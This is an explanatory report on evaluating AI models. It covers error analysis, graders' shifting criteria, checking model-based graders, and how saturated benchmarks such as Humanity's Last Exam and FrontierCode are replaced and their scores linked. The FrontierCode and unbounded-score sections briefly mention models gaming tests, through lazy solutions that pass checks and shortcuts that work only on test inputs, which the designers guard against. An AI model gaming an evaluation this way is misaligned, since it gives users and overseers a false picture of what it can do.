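
None of these methods can reveal a failure that no task covers. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach the course behind *AI Evals*, consider error analysis the most important part of evaluation. It means reading what the product did with real users and sorting the failures:

1. The team collects about 100 varied records of conversations, including the assistant's tool calls.
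2. Someone who understands the customers reads at least 30 and writes free-form notes on what went wrong. Since one mistake often causes others, the notes can start with the earliest.
3. The team groups similar notes into categories and counts the failures in each. A language model can suggest groupings, but a person should review them.
4. A language model searches the remaining records for similar failures, and the expert accepts or rejects each suggestion.
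5. The reading continues until new records stop adding categories or changing the existing ones.

The reader should record anything that makes the product less useful, whatever the cause. If the assistant tells a customer that an order has shipped but has no way to get the tracking link, the reader should note the missing link even though the model isn't at fault. The team then fixes the simple problems and writes tests for failures that persist. Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing tests for failures that nobody has seen yet.

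They also recommend keeping some randomly chosen conversations in every batch. A random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including a failure that affects 3% of conversations, but only a 63% chance of including one that affects 1%. To find rarer failures, the team can search complaints, unusually long conversations and repeated attempts. This search will find examples, but it can't show how common the failure is.

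Husain and Shankar usually see teams repeat the process every two to four weeks, and say that error analysis and evaluation took up 60% to 80% of development time on their own projects. They base their advice on experience and describe it as "sharp opinions" that work in most cases. Their guide includes no controlled study comparing it with other methods, but a team probably couldn't learn about unexpected failures without looking at real conversations or hearing complaints.

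### Why graders' criteria shift

Reading outputs also changes the reader's standards. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners to build graders for a system that picks out well-known people and things from tweets. The practitioners marked answers as good or bad, and the tool EvalGen suggested criteria and selected graders that matched their marks.

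Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answers, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two practitioners at first failed any answer with an entry that wasn't a proper noun. After reading more answers, they decided that only most of the entries had to be proper nouns. One of these two also gave some answers a bad mark only to be consistent with earlier marks, which hid another change of mind. Shankar and colleagues call this shifting of standards "criteria drift."

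The study was small, and each session with the tool lasted at most 40 minutes. The practitioners might have settled on stable criteria with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria changed in response to the particular answers people saw, but the study couldn't test this. If they are right, standards are most likely to shift when a new model starts making new kinds of mistakes, which is also when a team most wants to compare it with the old one.

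Suppose the shop's expert passes 80 of 100 answers in March. By June she has decided that the assistant needn't apologise when the customer is at fault, and she passes 88 answers from the new version. When she regrades the March answers by the June rule, 86 pass, so six points of the eight-point rise come from the softer rule and only two from improvement in the assistant.

The team can do this only if it saves the answers and a dated copy of the criteria along with the scores. Ideally, the expert regrades both sets without knowing which version produced which answer. *AI Evals* acknowledges that scores will stop being comparable as a suite changes, and suggests tracking longer trends with product measures such as how many customers leave.

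### Rechecking a model-based grader

When the criteria change, the team also has to retest any language model that applies them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion for medical conversations while keeping the answers the same, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8% of verdicts changed in the Gemma test and 32.2% in the Llama test. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been unclear, but a team still can't assume that a grader will follow a rewritten rule. Agreement among several model-based graders isn't enough either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) finds that clarifying the criteria without using human labels made such graders agree more with each other but no more with people.

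*AI Evals* recommends testing a model-based grader on 100 to 200 human-graded examples for each kind of failure. The team uses some of them in the grader's prompt, some to improve the grader, and 40% to 45% for a final test. The team should measure how many real failures the grader catches and how many good answers it passes, because each kind of error distorts the score differently.

For example, a grader might catch 80% of failures and pass 95% of good answers. If the shop's assistant really fails in 5% of conversations, the grader will flag 8.75% of them, and more than half of those flags will be false alarms. A perfect assistant would score only 95%, so the grader has lowered the suite's noise ceiling. The team can correct for this:

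true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

In this case, (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) gives the correct 5%. The correction is only as accurate as the rates used in it. If the team measured the 80% rate on 40 failures, that rate has a standard error of about 6 points.

A grader can also change after passing these tests, because the company that supplies the model may update it without notice. Li (2026) suggests in *Who Drifted* keeping a fixed set of answers with human grades and regularly having the current grader score some of them. The answers never change, so any lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. When a stricter grading prompt made the product seem worse, the method correctly attributed the change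 to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, rerunning an ordinary significance test after each new result, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

Li tested the method on two public datasets rather than a live product, but the idea is simple enough for most teams to use. The method depends on the human grades staying valid, so if the shop's expert changes her mind about apologies, she has to regrade the fixed answers too.

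### Who looks after the suite, and what it costs

Anthropic found that upkeep worked best when a dedicated team owned the shared software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks. It also encourages salespeople and customer support managers to contribute tasks. *AI Evals* recommends that one expert have the final say on quality, at least in small and medium-sized companies, to avoid conflicting grades. A product team can do both by letting many people propose tasks and having one person decide what counts as a pass.

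*AI Evals* bases how often to run a check on its cost, how many failures it still finds, and the harm from missing one. Before retiring a check that everything passes, the team should try to make it harder. In practice, the choices look like this:

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The assistant always passes, and code does the grading | Run the task on every change |
| The assistant always passes, the grader is expensive, and a failure would do limited harm | Run the task every two weeks or so, or retire it |
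| The assistant always passes, but a failure would be serious | Run the task before each release and write a harder version |
| The assistant fails although its work was good | Rewrite the task or grader, then rerun the versions under comparison |
| The shop has dropped the policy or feature | Delete the task |

Running the agent usually costs more than grading it. Ndzomga reports a median cost of $22 for one run of an airline customer-service benchmark with 50 tasks, or 44 cents a task. At that price, running 200 tasks ten times each would cost $880. Li's more expensive grader cost about 0.16 cents per short text, so grading the same 2,000 trials once would cost about $3, or somewhat more for long conversations. The expert's time is harder to reduce, because three model-based graders would need 300 to 600 human labels before the team could trust them, and more whenever the criteria change.

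## How are replacement suites built, and which designs last?

Designers replace a saturated suite by writing harder tasks, keeping the tasks private, renewing them on a schedule, collecting tasks that current models get wrong, or changing how they score the work. None of these methods has reliably kept a suite useful for long. The best models at first scored below 10% on two sets of expert questions, but both sets needed revised versions within two years. The coding benchmark FrontierCode got a new version in under five months. Tests with no maximum score may last longer, but most are too new to judge. Removing the tasks that models have already solved takes little work and can keep a suite useful for longer, but it can make the rankings unfair.

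### The old recipe

Most reasoning benchmarks have followed one recipe. The tasks use only text, an expert can do them within several hours, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts do better than models. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that this recipe is obsolete and that a new reasoning test has to give up at least one of its four restrictions.

Including more than text is probably the easiest way to make a benchmark harder. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models which step of the instructions first uses each part. The best models scored around 40%, although people seem to need well under half an hour for the task. One person can still make an interesting test of this kind in a week. But models' visual reasoning is improving quickly, so these tests may not stay hard for long.

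Longer tasks could include writing a C compiler as good as the ones programmers use, or playing a long series of card games that requires learning from earlier ones. But length alone doesn't protect a benchmark from saturation. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a very large input, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

Benchmarks that give up easy grading have to rely on expert judgement, while those that no longer require people to outperform models set problems that people can't solve or score beyond the human level. Epoch AI expects all four directions to have plenty of room, though they will take more time and money. It has an interest in this argument because it runs a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. The old recipe also still works a little better than Epoch AI suggests, since the best score on a recent set of expert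 questions, most of them text with short answers, is only 68%.

### Harder questions and their errors

Those questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI built after models passed 90% on MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 contributors supplied its 2,500 questions. Scale AI says the prize pool was $500,000. The designers accepted a question only if leading models failed it. At launch in January 2025, models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*.

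Keeping only the questions that a model fails also raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key, and a model answers 90% of the sound ones correctly. It fails 95 of the 950 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so more than a third of the questions kept are faulty unless reviewers catch them.

Humanity's Last Exam did contain faulty questions and answers. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), a separate project to check and repair the exam, 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged and the team revised another 1,143. Where the question or its reference answer had been wrong, models' scores rose by 30 to 40 points after the repair, so many of their earlier failures on those questions were due to errors in the exam.

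CAIS and Scale AI have since made their own cleaned version, HLE-Diamond, with input from research communities. It has 1,000 questions, 272 of which include an image. The questions are split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, which shows where models differ. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 64%. Both scored 78% on reasoning, so the whole lead came from knowledge, where they scored 58% and 50%.

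The cleaning made scores less precise. With 1,000 questions instead of 2,500, the standard error of a score near 68% rises from 0.9 points to 1.5. That loss is worth accepting because extra questions with wrong answer keys make a score more precise but less accurate.

### What happens when designers remove solved tasks

CritPt is a set of research-level physics problems modelled on projects a new researcher might take on. More than 50 physicists wrote the problems and kept them all unpublished. Epoch AI says expert review averaged over 40 hours per problem. The Decoder reported that the best model scored 9.1% in late 2025.

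In 2026 the physicists corrected errors and vague wording and released CritPt v2, which has 70 problems. When Artificial Analysis ran it, seven leading models each solved the same 30 problems in all five attempts. Those 30 make up 43% of the test, while the best score on the original version was 35.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. The corrections can't account for the whole increase, because models now also get a tool for running code.

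Artificial Analysis removed the 30 solved problems and uses the remaining 40 in its overall index. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on them in October 2026. If it also solves the other 30, its score on the full test is

(30 + 0.72 × 40) / 70 = 84%

Either way, the equivalent of about 11 problems remains unsolved, but the shorter test makes the gaps between models look wider. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 11 points, or 4.4 problems, on the hard subset. On all 70 problems, the same 4.4-problem lead would be 6.3 points. If both models solve the easy problems every time, removing them saves money but adds no evidence about which model is better.

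The filter can also penalise the models that designers used to build it. Those models got full marks on every problem that was taken away. A new model might have failed a few of them, and the filter hides those failures. In this example, two models are equally good on the full test:

| | Solved of the 30 removed | Solved of the 40 kept | Score on all 70 | Score on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model used as a filter | 30 | 26 | 80% | 65% |
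| New model | 28 | 28 | 80% | 70% |

The filter alone gives the new model a five-point lead. The effect is probably small for CritPt v2, because a problem that seven models always solve is likely to be easy for an eighth.

Keeping only the tasks that one model fails is much worse. Suppose the shop's assistant fails 40 of 200 new conversations, and the team makes those 40 its new capability suite. A rival version also fails 40 of the 200, but only 20 of those failures are the same. The rival passes half of the new suite and the current assistant passes none, although they are equally good. Rerunning the current assistant would correct for failures caused by bad luck, but the assistant would still fail wherever it has a real weakness. The team should compare the two on all 200 conversations.

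The same selection effect lowers a new benchmark's first scores. Humanity's Last Exam is difficult, but models scored below 10% at launch partly because the designers had thrown out the questions that models got right.

### FrontierCode and its private tasks

Keeping tasks private stops their answers from leaking into training data. Tests with private tasks or withheld answers now make up 60% of the weight in Artificial Analysis' index. Models can still get better at the work being tested, and Akhtar and colleagues found that the private benchmarks in their study were about as saturated as the public ones. Privacy also makes errors in a benchmark harder to find. Several teams could audit SWE-bench Pro because many of its tasks were public.

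FrontierCode is a private coding benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. It tests whether an open-source project's maintainers would accept a model's change into the project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June with 150 tasks. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

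The maintainers sort their grading criteria into blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and less serious quality criteria, such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

One FrontierCode task is to write a function that prints warnings, for use throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to use the new function for the first line of a long warning and print the other lines directly. The output is the same, but if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. This solution would pass an ordinary test but fails one of FrontierCode's blockers.

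Some of the grading methods address problems in SWE-bench. A language model can adapt the reference tests to the function names in a solution, so a correct fix doesn't fail for using different names. The graders also run the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the fault.

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately lazy solution and checks that an unusual but valid one is accepted. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to see whether their scores spread out. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, looks for other ways to cheat, and a Cognition researcher reviews every task.

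### From version 1.1 to 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the version released on 27 October. The suite now has 132 tasks, and more than 20 maintainers again spent over 40 hours per task, or at least 5,280 hours in total. Compared with version 1.0, the tasks come from 55% more projects, have 43% more blocking criteria, and now include security fixes and performance work. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1.

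Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If a request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code, the model should fix both. This resembles a fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where some tests checked for things the task hadn't mentioned. The difference is whether a competent programmer would have known to do the extra work. Cognition limits the criteria to what an agent can be expected to infer from the request and the existing code. The standard is reasonable, but outsiders can't check how well the tasks meet it.

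Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
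| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

FrontierCode 1.1 was far from its ceiling when Cognition replaced it, but it had stopped separating models well. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10.4 points on version 1.1 to 27.8 on its replacement. If the scores were simple pass rates, the old gap would be only 1.5 standard errors on the 100-task main set that Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes. The new gap, on 132 tasks, would be about five standard errors, with a standard error of about 5.5 points. Both calculations probably overstate the noise, since FrontierCode averages several runs and gives partial scores.

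Artificial Analysis ran version 2.0 with its own harness and got almost the same results as Cognition for the top two models, 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42% for GPT-6 Astra. This is good evidence that Cognition's harness didn't create the two models' lead. But both organisations used the same tasks and criteria, so the agreement doesn't show that the criteria are fair.

### Should a vendor write the test it competes on?

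Cognition has its own coding model, SWE-2, so it had an opportunity to favour itself. It chose the projects, approved the criteria and decided when to publish. It could also train SWE-2 on similar work without using the test tasks. Other developers can ask to have their models tested, but they can't study the tasks as closely as Cognition's staff can.

The results don't look like favouritism, because the company's own model, SWE-2, lost ground on version 2.0. It went from 4.6 points behind the leader to 21.6. It also fell from third place to sixth, but that means little because only 4.7 points separate those places on version 2.0.

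The simplest explanation for the fall is that the new tasks are harder in ways that the two leading models handle better than the other models do. SWE-2 could instead have been too closely adapted to the style of version 1.1, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Cognition did not make, lost about as much.

Deciding what counts as good code introduces a less obvious bias. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) objects that the first version only moved this decision from a single annotator to a group of maintainers and Cognition researchers. The group's judgement may be more consistent, but it is still subjective. A company that sells an autonomous agent has reason to reward a model for guessing unstated wishes, while some customers would rather the model asked.

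Cognition's accuracy claims also need an outside check. Lu and colleagues report an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-bench Pro in one place and 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks in another. These measures differ because misclassifications also include correct solutions that the graders reject. An independent group with confidential access to a random sample of tasks could check the claims without making the tasks public.

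### Tasks that change on a schedule

LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. LiveBench periodically replaces some of its questions. If evaluators score a model only on problems published after its training data ends, the model can't have memorised the answers.

New problems are not necessarily harder. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped two saturated benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, along with MMLU-Pro. AIME 2025 comes from a mathematics contest that sets new problems every year. It had joined the index only five months earlier, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Contest organisers write problems for people, whose ability changes little from year to year.

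Renewal also makes it harder to compare scores over time, because this month's tasks may be easier than last month's. Designers can reduce this problem by running a few older models on every new set. Humanity's Last Exam has a renewable version too, HLE-Rolling, which opened to new questions in October 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025).

A product team has a better source of new tasks than a contest does, because its customers' requests change with the product. If the shop starts selling subscriptions, the next batch of conversations will include disputes about renewals. Tasks drawn from those disputes measure something the old suite didn't cover, whether or not they are harder.

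### Tasks written to defeat current models

Dynabench, which Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, had people build benchmarks by writing examples that a model would get wrong. Each writer saw the model's answer at once and kept trying until it made a mistake. Other people then checked that the example was fair. Researchers could train a better model on the failures and begin another round.

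The method finds weaknesses quickly, but each round targets a particular model. That model's score on the round is artificially low, for the same reason that the shop's current assistant gets zero on the conversations it failed. The failures people find may also be too unusual to matter in practice.

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid odd examples by choosing everyday questions that are easy to explain, easy to solve, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form families of four closely related questions.

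The top five models get 96% to 98% of the individual prompts right. To leave room for improvement, Kelly and colleagues also require a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly, which the same five models do 85.8% of the time on average. Most of that drop would be expected from the stricter rule alone, since a model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time, independently, would complete 89% of families. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers across all the models tested, and longer reasoning helps much less with these errors than with text.

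Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind is also offering $50,000 in a three-week hackathon for tasks that leading models still fail. This should be a cheap way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how often ordinary users encounter them, because the organisers are deliberately collecting failures.

### Scores with no upper limit

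A test can measure how well a model does a task instead of whether it can do it. AlgoTune measures how much faster a model can make numerical programs run. PostTrainBench measures how well a model can improve another model by training it further. Such tests may have a human result for comparison, but Epoch AI points out that they can stay useful after a model surpasses it.

A program can still only run so fast on a given machine, and a model might find a shortcut that works only on the test inputs. The value of a gain is also hard to judge. Doubling a program's speed from 2 to 4 times the original saves a quarter of the original running time, but doubling it from 20 to 40 times saves only 2.5%.

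Comparing models with each other removes the ceiling in a different way. Artificial Analysis rates models on AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks, partly by asking judges which of two pieces of work is better. The resulting Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, has no maximum. To include it in an index, however, Artificial Analysis has to convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

(rating − 500) / 2,000

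The leader's rating of 1812 becomes 0.66, and any rating above 2500 would count as 1. Artificial Analysis says it may change these limits as models improve. Even without a limit, ratings bunch together once judges can't tell two excellent pieces of work apart.

### Open problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems uses unsolved mathematics problems that people have attempted and whose solutions a program can check. There is no answer to leak, and a solution is valuable in itself.

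Unsolved problems are poor at comparing models. Until one is solved, every model scores zero on it, and nobody knows whether any model is close to a solution. Once a solution is public, later models may have learned it from training data. Epoch AI acknowledges that such problems are hard to devise and may not suit a simple accuracy score.

The supply of open problems may also shrink faster than designers expect. Kelly and colleagues cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and a computer-checked formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, both achieved with AI. A list of open problems gives good evidence of what the best system can do, but it needs regular replacement and won't help a buyer choose between two ordinary models.

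### Work judged by experts

For work with no single right answer, Epoch AI suggests using the methods people already use to judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. Evaluators could similarly submit a model's paper to a conference, its article to a law review, or its story to a competition.

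An existing contest already has judges and standards, so designers who use one to test models don't have to find judges or write standards themselves. But a contest may happen only once a year and give each model few attempts, so luck matters a lot. Judges also disagree, and most won't have time to read hundreds of entries from different versions of a model. A contest is also saturated if every leading model wins a gold medal.

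FrontierCode needs less expert time because the maintainers write down their standards once, and tests and a language model then apply them to every solution. This makes it practical to test many models several times. However, a good solution of a kind the maintainers didn't anticipate may lose points, whereas a human judge could recognise its merit.

### What the designs cost and how long they last

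The figures below on cost and useful life are the best available, but they are limited. Few designers publish a budget, and hours, prizes and numbers of contributors can't be combined into one total.

| Example | Design | Known cost | Useful life so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Harder questions | Unknown | Released in late 2023, dropped from Artificial Analysis' index in September 2026 |
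| Humanity's Last Exam | Harder questions | $500,000 in prizes, nearly 1,000 contributors | Replaced in the index by a cleaned version after 21 months |
| CritPt | Private expert problems | Over 40 hours of review per problem | Best score of 9.1% in late 2025; 30 of 70 revised problems removed as solved in October 2026 |
| FrontierCode, first series | Private tasks with expert criteria | Over 40 hours per task, or at least 6,000 hours | New version after less than five months |
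| LiveCodeBench | Scheduled renewal | Contest sites supply the problems | Dropped from the index in January 2026 |
| Humanity's First Exam | Tasks chosen for surprising failures | $50,000 for the hackathon alone | Top models scored 96% to 98% per prompt at launch |

GPQA Diamond lasted longest, but that doesn't show its design was best, because it came out when models were much weaker and improving more slowly than when newer tests came out. Tests are also replaced for reasons besides saturation. Artificial Analysis has removed some for reasons such as wanting more agent tasks, and Cognition chose to replace FrontierCode 1.1 when its best score was 54.6%.

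Replacements seem to be coming faster. In Artificial Analysis' index, Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of command-line work, and τ²-Bench Telecom, a test of customer service, each lasted about nine months, and their successors each lasted about three. These are only two series in one index, and some of the changes were repairs, but a designer who spends a year building a test now risks finishing it too late.

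AI agents could reduce the cost. In ProgramBench, models must recreate 200 existing programs. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes how its designers used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose the projects, build the programs and write the tests. Having an existing program makes this easier, because running it shows the correct output. The shop has no such reference for whether an apology was adequate, so even if an agent drafted hundreds of new conversations overnight, the refund expert would still have to decide what a good answer is.

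## How can progress be compared across suites that have been replaced?

Scores on a retired suite and its replacement are on different scales, so the difference between them is meaningless. Comparing them requires linking, which means running some of the same models on both suites, or including some of the same tasks in both, and using the overlap to convert the scores. Readers can use linked scores to rank models and estimate how long one took to catch up with another. Linked scores have arbitrary units, and they become unreliable when the shared models had nearly perfect scores on the old suite.

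### Why a gap grew from 3 points to 12

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks. On 27 October 2026 the company released version 5 to replace version 4.3. The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leading model on version 4.3, but Artificial Analysis reported a gap of 12 points on version 5.

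Version 5 dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work, along with SciCode, which covers scientific programming, and AA-LCR, which covers reasoning over long documents. It gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Almost two-thirds of the weight is on tests that are new to the index or revised:

| Status in version 5 | Tests | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
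| New | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science | 30% |
| Revised | HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 35% |
| Kept | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 35% |

Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights, had 46. Four tests account for nearly all of that gap. Each test's contribution is the difference in scores multiplied by the test's weight:

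| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 28% at most | 15% | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 |

These four tests account for about 11 of the 12 points, although they have only half the weight. An index of these tests alone would show a gap of about 22 points, and an index of the other half would show about 2. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is in that other half. The size of the gap therefore depends on which kinds of work an index includes, and no set of weights is correct for every user.

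Version 5 also relies more on private tests, which would lower the score of a model tuned to public ones. This can't be the main explanation, because the two largest contributions come from Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, and neither keeps its tasks private. Artificial Analysis doesn't name the two models behind the 3-point gap, so the two versions may also compare different pairs. The best model with weights already available scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

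The leaders' scores are just as hard to compare. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported a score of 61 for Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version of the index. The index changed three times between that score and the 58 for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, so joining the two on a chart would give the misleading impression that Anthropic's models had got worse. Version 4.2 came out on 4 September, according to Artificial Analysis, and version 4.3 followed three days later.

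Running every old model on the new suite would put them all on one scale, but it is expensive and often uninformative. Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of AI progress, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November 2026 because version 5 had new scores for only the newest models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so measuring all historical models with a single set of benchmarks is a mistake. Old models would score close to zero on today's tests, just as new models score close to 100% on the old ones.

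### Linking with a logistic curve

Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit different papers. Their solution, item response theory, gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The same idea works for language models and whole suites. A model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here, θ is the model's ability, b is the suite's difficulty, and a is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the suite's difficulty scores 50%. Solving for ability gives

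θ = b + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a

where s is the score as a fraction.

Suppose the old suite has a difficulty of 0 and both suites have a slope of 1. Model A scores 95% on the old suite and 30% on the new one. Model B came out later, so it was run only on the new suite, where it scores 50%.

1. A's ability is ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94.
2. A's 30% on the new suite puts it ln(0.3 / 0.7), or 0.85 units, below that suite's difficulty. The new suite's difficulty is therefore 2.94 + 0.85 = 3.79.
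3. B scores 50% on the new suite, so its ability is also 3.79.
4. With that ability, B would score about 98% on the old suite.

B is 0.85 units better than A on either suite. This produces a gap of 3 points on the old suite, where both models are near the top of the curve, and 20 points on the new one, where they are in the steep middle. The open-weight gap could have grown from 3 points to 12 in the same way, with no change in the models. Rerunning old models is also of limited use, because on this curve a model that scored 50% on the old suite would score only 2% on the new one.

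### How a small error spreads

The link in this example depends entirely on model A. If the old suite has 500 tasks, the standard error of A's 95% is about one point, so A could easily have scored 94% or 96%:

| A's score on the old suite | Difficulty of the new suite |
|---|---|
| 94% | 3.60 |
| 95% | 3.79 |
| 96% | 4.03 |

A one-point error shifts the new suite's estimated difficulty by about 0.2 units, almost a quarter of B's lead over A. That lead doesn't change, because both models were tested on the new suite, but the error affects every comparison between a model tested only on the new suite and one tested only on the old suite. For example, B's lead over a model that scored 70% on the old suite could be from 2.75 to 3.18 units.

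The error would be much smaller if A had scored lower. At a score of 50%, one point on the old suite moves the difficulty by 0.04 units, while a drop from 99% to 98% moves it by 0.70. A team should therefore link two suites using models with middling scores on both, which means building the new suite before the old one is saturated. Averaging over several shared models also reduces the error.

Broken tasks can distort the comparison more than chance can. The formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, but suppose broken tasks limit the maximum score on the old suite to 96%. A's score of 95% then means that it passed 99% of the valid tasks, and its ability is 4.55 instead of 2.94. The estimated difficulty of the new suite also rises by 1.6 units, which is nearly twice B's lead over A.

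One shared model also isn't enough to tell whether the suites have the same slope. Suppose a second shared model, C, scored 70% on the old suite and 10% on the new one. With a slope of 1, C should have scored only 5% on the new suite. Fitting both models exactly gives the new suite a slope of 0.64 and a difficulty of 4.26, so B's lead over A becomes 1.32 units instead of 0.85. Two shared models are just enough to estimate the two unknowns, which leaves no data to check the fit. A third would make it possible to test whether a logistic curve is a reasonable description.

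For the shop, this means saving old versions of its assistant, including their prompts and tools, and running three or four of them on each new suite. It may have to run them promptly, because the supplier can withdraw the old model. The shop can also link the suites through shared tasks by carrying about forty old conversations into the new suite, as long as some versions still fail them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

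Epoch AI uses this approach on a large scale. Its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combined nearly 40 benchmarks at launch. The index builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one numerical scale. Few models have been tested on all the benchmarks, but each has been tested on several, and these overlaps make it possible to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

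Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. It uses only benchmark scores, so a model's release date and the computing power used to train it do not affect its rating. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can differ in how long they stay useful. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark better separates models of nearly equal ability, but it saturates sooner.

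According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Extending the 14-point trend from the first reasoning model's score gives about 167 for that month, so Fable 5.2 was roughly half a year ahead of the trend.

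Each score has a 90% interval, the range of plausible values under the fit. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that range equals five and a half months of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7 is well inside it. The intervals are usually narrower near the two anchor models, which have no interval because they define the scale. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 54, with an interval from 33 to 72.

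Overlapping intervals don't necessarily mean that two models are tied. Much of the uncertainty about a new model comes from not knowing how hard the new benchmarks are compared with the ones GPT-5 was tested on, and the same uncertainty applies to a rival tested on the same new benchmarks. In the worked example, the one-point error moved A and B by the same amount, so the gap between them didn't change. A direct comparison on the benchmarks both models share is better evidence of which one is ahead.

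### The Progress Index and the lag in days

Artificial Analysis released its own linked scale, the Progress Index, alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The company describes the scale as consistent over time, so that users can compare models released years apart. Like Epoch AI's scale, it uses item response theory, but it draws on the company's own evaluations, whereas Epoch AI combines its own results with scores from developers and public leaderboards. The Progress Index is for charts that cover several years, while the Intelligence Index is still the better guide to how models do on current work.

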